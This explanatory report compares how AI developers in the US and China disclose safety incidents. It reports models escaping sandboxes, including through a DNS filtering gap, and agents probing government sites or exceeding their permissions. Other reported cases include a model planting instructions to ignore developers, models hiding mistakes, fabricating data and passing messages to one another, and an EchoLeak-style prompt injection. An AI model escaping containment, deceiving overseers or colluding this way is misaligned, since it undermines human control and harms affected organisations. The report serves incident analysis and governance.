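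The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tries to judge safety itself in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts graded each company in each area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

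| Company | Home country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, US-owned | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
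| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The five American-owned companies averaged 1.78 on the index and the three Chinese ones 0.74. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities. This supports SemiAnalysis's claim that they publish little about such tests. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about twice the gap between the two national averages, so grades vary more by company than by country.

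The grade for information sharing is a poor guide to whether a company admits its failures. Only one of its ten indicators concerns serious incidents and notifying governments. Two others are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The five companies that answered the survey ranked in the top five overall. Their answers gave the experts more evidence, so their higher grades may partly reflect cooperation with the institute. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before a series of serious incidents that summer.

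Chinese law may produce some accountability that outsiders can't see. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers noted that binding Chinese rules on content labeling and incident reporting gave Chinese developers a stronger baseline than Western developers on some indicators. Incident reports under those rules go to officials, who have no general duty to publish them.

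### Promises in risk policies

OpenAI's main risk policy is its Preparedness Framework. One danger it describes is a model that can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, safety experts said the company might already have crossed a limit set in its own policy, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026). They could make that argument only because OpenAI had published the limit. However, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed it and can rewrite the policy. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause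 on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI has a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI said it published the framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that the framework responded to California's requirement that developers disclose how they manage risk. These requirements clearly prompted the disclosure, though OpenAI might have written much of the content without them.

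DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the index came out in July 2026, which contributed to its failing grade. Around the start of December, it published a policy on "systemic risk". Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. It also sets stricter safety requirements for releasing DeepSeek's most advanced models.

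These four risks closely match the four that the EU's code asks developers to assess, and "systemic risk" is also the EU's term. DeepSeek may have written the policy with European regulators in mind, but the wording is only indirect evidence, because American companies use similar categories and DeepSeek could have borrowed them from a competitor.

### Incident reports from American developers

By August 2026, three American developers had disclosed that their models had gained access to computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached limited private data at Hugging Face. Someone had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access during a test, so they did not have to escape, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing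 had hacked another organization's system. An independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly and left the model with internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

Meta's disclosure came a few weeks after OpenAI's. Meta may have waited for a rival to disclose first, as carmakers seem to do with recalls, but three companies are too few to establish a pattern. The companies may also have looked harder for such incidents after hearing about the one involving Hugging Face, which would mean they were learning from it rather than timing their disclosures strategically.

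#### Six more cases from OpenAI

On 16 September, OpenAI published reports on six other incidents. These were closer to near misses, and several took place entirely inside the company's own systems. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to its future self into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
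- During training, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the earnings data it needed, it made the data up.
- Models uploaded files to public websites on two occasions without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal file store as a message board to exchange requests and answers.
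- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

Other developers can use this list to check their own models, for example by looking for messages the models leave one another in shared storage or instructions hidden in their summaries. But the earliest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before rivals heard of it.

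OpenAI introduced a faster procedure at the same time. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, take longer. Legal or security concerns can also delay the release of details.

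These targets are voluntary, and OpenAI decides which one applies. An employee who wants to publish an incident but is overruled can appeal only to the company's senior leadership. Pilots avoid this problem by reporting to NASA instead of their employer. A month later, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI showed the danger of relying on such internal arrangements. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral, but an employee who fears being fired will probably be slower to flag an incident.

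#### The September pause

Four days after OpenAI published its six reports, another model escaped its restricted environment. OpenAI was training an agent to search for information, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot service.

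The sequence was as follows:

1. On 20 September, the agent reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped that training run.
2. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later, it halted training of its latest models, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
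3. By 26 September, the pause was in the news. It covered training, testing and any work with tools by the company's most capable models.
4. On 1 October, OpenAI ended the pause.
5. On 18 November, it published a longer account of its new safeguards.

The public therefore learned of the pause within six days of the escape. OpenAI had been slower to disclose an earlier pause, which followed the Hugging Face hack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that pause on 18 August, and Condon dates it to July, so it was probably over before the public heard.

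OpenAI's explanation was unusually specific and gave competitors much more usable information than Xiaomi's recall notice did. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company acknowledged that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A competitor that trains its agents on a stored copy of the web can test its own filter for the same gap.

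A week after the escape, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce a structured, documented safety case before continuing any frontier training run of this type. It acknowledged that nobody can yet make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September incident illustrates the problem, because one of the main assumptions in the existing safety case was false.

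By November, OpenAI had cut off live internet access for all its frontier training, and its strongest models were continually testing the containment for weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop. Under the August procedures, monitoring tools had up to 30 minutes to raise an alert after detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which left up to an hour in which a fast agent could do a lot of damage.

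OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI's account of the federal websites was less complete. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon's report appeared, and the department said it had found no evidence that its website was affected. OpenAI did warn the agencies involved, but without Transluce, the public would have heard only about agents that gathered and reposted public information.

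### MiniMax's warning about M4

In December 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax described alarming abilities in its new open-weight model, M4. Ma reported that in tests and training, the model broke published cryptographic schemes that had no known breaks. It also found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and combined flaws to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's infrastructure. In response, the company strengthened its internal security. It restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to a limited number of approved Chinese research institutions.

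This disclosure covered test results and possibly also an incident. Ma does not say whether M4 attacked the company's systems in a planned exercise or unexpectedly, and the difference matters to other developers. Engineers would have been watching a planned exercise, but an unexpected attack would mean that MiniMax's containment had failed in much the same way as OpenAI's.

MiniMax also had commercial reasons to publish these results. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and investors may see a model's ability to break encryption as proof that the company has caught up with its American rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic discoveries of their own that month. A company that advertises a dangerous ability still gives a useful warning, but it has less reason to disclose failures that make it look incompetent.

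Ma's report appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper that presented the disclosures as evidence of Chinese responsibility. It quoted an academic who called the tighter rules "self-initiated". Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had reportedly announced new restrictions at about the same time. The companies may have been following one another, or officials may have encouraged all of them. The newspaper's praise suggests that the government at least approved.

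### Who can check what developers say

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can use a subpoena to learn about an incident that a company chose not to publish, but it normally keeps the documents confidential while it investigates.

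The investigation could also make risk policies less informative. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and it can more easily show that a company deceived customers if the company broke a precise promise. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to promise less.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The lawsuits concern harm to the public rather than models escaping from tests, but they could still bring internal safety records into court, as the Meltons' case against GM did.

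Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were going through a voluntary US government review whose details were not public. By contrast, CAISI, the government's center for testing AI, published a detailed assessment of a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It also found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. The government has an interest in finding fault with Chinese technology, so this favorable result makes the assessment somewhat more credible.

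CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's cooperation because anyone can download the model. Open-weight models are therefore easier to check than closed ones, even when the developer publishes no test results. But their safeguards are weaker, because people who run the models on their own computers can get around them.

China is also building an official safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. In July 2026, a research center under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help create it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the benchmark would cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It would test for 31 risks, the same number as in China's main recommended standard for generative AI, so it probably shares that standard's emphasis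 on content. None of the six areas clearly covers a model that escapes from a sandbox.

Companies that help design the test can contribute knowledge that officials lack, but they may also steer it toward problems they have already solved. The benchmark would be most useful to other developers and to customers if the ministry published each model's name and score, which CAICT has mostly not done.

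### Reasons for disclosure

Most of these disclosures had more than one cause, and companies rarely explain their motives fully. The table gives the most likely cause of each disclosure and the main reason to doubt it.

| Disclosure | Type | Most likely reason | Ground for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Risk policy | Law in California and the EU | OpenAI already had a voluntary policy |
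| DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk | Risk policy | EU rules | Rivals use the same categories, and Chinese officials may have encouraged it |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face hack | Incident report | An outside victim could have revealed it | OpenAI might have disclosed it anyway |
| OpenAI's six reports | Incident reports | The company's own choice, under political pressure | Some of the conduct left traces on public websites |
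| OpenAI's September pause | Incident report | The company's own choice, under political pressure | Outsiders were already investigating its agents |
| MiniMax's account of M4 | Test results | Competition for customers and investors | The company also restricted the model |

OpenAI's six reports are the best evidence that a developer will disclose failures when the law doesn't require it. In the reporting model, OpenAI was unlikely to be caught if it concealed the incidents that stayed inside its own systems. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed, and that it hoped to inform future regulation. A company that publishes first has a better chance of shaping the rules that later bind its competitors. It also looks more responsible to lawmakers, who by August were stepping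 up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

The White House applied much less pressure. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump said afterward that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

In China, the growing capability of AI models may be creating pressure to take safety more seriously. Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the country's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. MiniMax and DeepSeek have published warnings and promises. OpenAI's September report went further by giving the date of a particular failure, the control that failed and the false assumption behind it, which are the details another developer needs to check its own systems.

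## How do AI failures differ from failures of trains, drones, batteries and medicines?

Lessons from trains, drones, batteries and medicines apply to AI only where the failures are similar. AI failures are often harder to notice and explain. They can be very easy or almost impossible to correct, depending on whose computers run the model. A full account of a failure may also help an attacker.

### Failures without wreckage

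The collision near Wenzhou left four railway cars below a viaduct, so officials could dispute its cause but could not deny that it had happened. An AI failure may be harder to notice because it can consist of bad answers scattered over many conversations. If a medical chatbot holds a million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, it misleads 100 people a day. Each of them sees only one answer, and a hospital that treats one of them may know that the patient came in late but not that a chatbot gave them bad advice.

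The developer is best placed to find the pattern, because it can search all the conversations, but automatic monitors miss a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Many of those were probably ordinary service faults, which customers notice more easily than subtly bad advice. The paper also found no widely adopted system that collects AI near misses as NASA's does for pilots.

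This weakens the main advantage of a decentralized system. Journalists, lawyers and rivals exposed several of the faults in the older industries, but they usually started from a fire, a crash or a sick person. An official with the right to read a developer's logs could look for faults without waiting for visible harm. In principle this could help China, but its AI rules mainly cover illegal content, and an inspector checking for that would not notice bad medical advice.

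Outsiders have a better chance of noticing failures by AI agents, because agents leave traces on other people's systems, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face hack. But OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent that hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the warning signs had appeared inside the company first.

### Failures before release

Most of the trains, cars and batteries in the earlier cases failed after customers had begun using them. An AI model can be dangerous during training or testing, when only the developer's staff can see it. Experimental medicines are the most similar, since they can also do harm before they go on sale. But a drug trial involves patients and doctors who may report problems, and an AI training run may have no one outside the developer who could do the same.

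A state-coordinated system should have the advantage here because its officials already supervise the main developers, but the United States may intervene more than its laws suggest. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government networks, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He adds that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He names neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, American officials can stop a dangerous model before release, but other developers never learn what was wrong with it.

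### What an investigator needs

Even an investigator who hears of a failure may struggle to explain it. Take the earlier example of an agent that deletes a hotel company's booking database and edits the log to hide its mistake. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of such an incident into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, for instance training that rewarded it for appearing to finish tasks.
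- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a customer giving the agent permission to delete backups.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in carrying out the job, such as treating the live database as an old copy. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

One incident can involve all three, and each needs a different repair. The developer would have to change the training, but the hotel company could remove the permission the same day. The table applies the paper's list of useful records to this example.

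| Record | What it could show about the deleted database |
|---|---|
| Instructions and files the agent received | Whether the request was ambiguous, or someone had hidden a command in a file |
| Reasoning trace, answers and actions | Whether the agent misidentified the database or recognized it and deleted it anyway |
| Logs from the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) | Whether a filter failed, or an error message never reached the model |
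| Model version and history of changes | Whether a recent update introduced the behavior |
| Tool permissions, actions and errors | Whether the agent had more access than the job required |
| Settings, such as the degree of randomness | How to run the same task again under the same conditions |

The reasoning trace, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that traces do not always match the process that produced the answer. Training can make this worse. If developers penalize a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating without mentioning it.

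Sometimes the developer cannot find the cause either. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with its own training records, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. This failure is closer to Perrow's unforeseen interactions than the Wenzhou signal failure was, because no engineer could have traced it to a single component.

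AI investigators have one advantage over the police in Incheon, who lost the battery's data in the fire. With the right version, software and settings, they can rerun an exact copy of the model. But reproducing a rare failure can take many runs. If an agent deletes the wrong database once in 1,000 runs on average, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once.

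AI companies may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of almost all storage. Short storage protects privacy, but a hotel that discovered a missing archive after two months might find that the logs had already been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a customer's money.

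Outsiders rarely see any of these records. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices don't include the reason Copilot followed the instructions. A competitor therefore cannot tell whether its own assistant has the same weakness, or whether Microsoft removed the cause or only blocked one route. Public incident databases don't supply this information either, because they rely mainly on news stories and voluntary reports.

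A government could require developers to keep these records, as China does with battery data from electric cars, while competition alone is unlikely to make them do so. Interpreting the records takes specialists who are free to contradict the developer, which favors a decentralized system. Open-weight models complicate this comparison because foreign researchers can rerun many Chinese models themselves, though downloading a model does not give them its training records or a customer's logs.

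### Correcting hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can change it for every user at once. Some corrections take only a few lines of text. In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok (the standing instructions that accompany each conversation), and the chatbot began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI could reverse that change without asking users to install anything, whereas Li Auto spent months replacing the batteries in its recalled Megas.

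The same speed spreads mistakes. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users reached them as easily as a fix would have. Developers can limit the damage by releasing each update to a small share of users first, which is a version of Perrow's modular design.

Regulators can trace most car owners through registration records, but nobody keeps a register of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so the developer can only offer a corrected version and hope people use it.

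A high correction rate also reduces risk less for a dangerous open-weight model than for a battery. Li Auto removed most of the fire risk by replacing 97.5 percent of the batteries, but if 97.5 percent of the people running such a model switched to a safer version, an attacker could still use one of the remaining copies.

The greatest strength of China's system in the earlier cases was its power to act nationwide after an accident. After Wenzhou, for example, Beijing could slow high-speed trains across the country. That power is less effective for open-weight models, the best of which come from Chinese developers. Beijing could order a developer in China to withdraw a model and Chinese companies to stop using it, but it could not order a hospital in Brazil to stop running the model on its own computers. Central authority over these models therefore matters most before release, which is when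 MiniMax restricted M4.

This weakness comes from how a company distributes its models, not from its country's political system. Any developer, American or Chinese, gives up control of a model by publishing its weights and keeps control by only hosting it. For hosted models, China's ability to make every domestic company act at once would still be an advantage.

### The cryptography disclosure

Explaining how a model broke an encryption scheme might help someone read other people's messages, whereas an account of the broken rail at Adamuz does not help anyone derail another train.

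On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. Their joint statement said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reported that the NSA had called them a "significant threat" to encryption. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a serious weakness can take years to exploit, but the public had no details to help reconcile them.

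Some companies knew more. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing but could not yet share all the details, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). He advised organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. These methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets that week.

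Anthropic and OpenAI explained a little more on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

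In this case, the AI had found flaws in other people's technology and had not itself malfunctioned. But developers face the same choice about disclosure whenever they find in testing that a model can do something dangerous.

#### When to withhold details

The companies were probably right to withhold their methods. Attackers could use them, and defenders can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing how to break the old ones. Anthropic had been more open when publication carried less risk. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Shortly before the December warning, the company published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. It had first shown those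 results to outside cryptographers, who could look for errors.

The secrecy still had drawbacks. VandeHei dates the private discussions to the summer. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so organizations that kept using the old encryption methods that autumn may have given them more data to collect without knowing the danger had grown.

Organizations also have to decide how quickly to replace expensive equipment without knowing how serious the weaknesses are. Their best clue may be what better-informed companies are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027. A presidential order from June gives organizations until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems, and federal agencies until 2035 to finish. But AI developers have unusually valuable secrets to protect, so their schedule may be too fast for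 a typical company.

Withholding the dates is harder to justify. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without knowing when the companies found them. An attacker would learn little from the month of discovery, though it might be a clue to which model was responsible.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, much as China's Ministry of Railways did. It breaks foreign codes, so it may benefit from a weakness that few people know about. Here it seems to have favored disclosure, since VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected. He also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly for fear that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed to pause.

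The episode looked more like state coordination than decentralized checking. Developers told the government privately, officials helped decide what to publish, and rivals and journalists found out months later.

Secrecy does more harm when the withheld detail concerns a safeguard that other developers also use. Once OpenAI had closed the gap in its filter, its account of its September pause would have been of little use to an attacker. If OpenAI had kept the gap secret, competitors with the same gap would have remained exposed. Before withholding a detail, a developer could ask whether other people need it to protect themselves, and whether it would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company. The developer could also set a date to reconsider the decision, so that a temporary secret doesn't become permanent.

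### Sharing incidents across borders

Developers in different countries build models in similar ways, so a failure in San Francisco may recur in Hangzhou. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* proposes a standard incident report that any country could use while choosing its own response. The OECD cut 88 possible items of information to 29, of which seven are mandatory. If regulators in Seoul, Paris and Ottawa all used this report, they could more easily notice that one model had caused trouble in all three places.

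A standard reporting form is of little use if nobody has to submit it, and most of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's study lacked stable reporting arrangements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that governments face, including who reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, how to enforce the duty to report, and what happens after a report is submitted. A standard form mainly settles what a report contains. The OECD defines an AI incident by actual harm and calls a potential incident a "hazard", so governments that collected reports only of incidents would leave out most near misses.

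China is not an OECD member, but in September 2026 it separately agreed with the United States to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and China's State Council referred to "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

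Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. Such warnings could help if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and began attacking foreign networks. The channel is less suited to the routine exchange of information about near misses, which requires technical staff on both sides and many non-urgent reports.

One objection is that rivals will not share information about failures. A company may lose customers by admitting a failure, and a government may fear that the details will reveal how capable its best models are. The American officials who worried about China stealing cryptographic research are unlikely to approve sending Beijing a detailed report on the same models.

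Many safety lessons, however, reveal little about capabilities. For example, advice to check whether a training environment can reach the internet through the Domain Name System is useful to any developer but does not explain how to train a better model. Regulators already exchange warnings of this kind about drones. Britain, Singapore and Australia all alerted pilots to the faulty Matrice batteries without needing DJI's designs.

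AI companies have also set some precedent. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models and published this unflattering result. But both companies are American, and tests of public models are much less sensitive than reports of internal failures.

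Safety and capability are not always separable. With the cryptographic discoveries, the method that exposed the danger was itself the dangerous capability. Even the advice about the Domain Name System implies that a rival's agent was able to find the gap. Developers could reduce this problem by sharing the safeguard that failed, the conditions in which it failed and a way to test for the same fault, while keeping prompts, model weights and attack code private. A Chinese laboratory that distrusted a warning from OpenAI could then check the warning by running the test on its own system.
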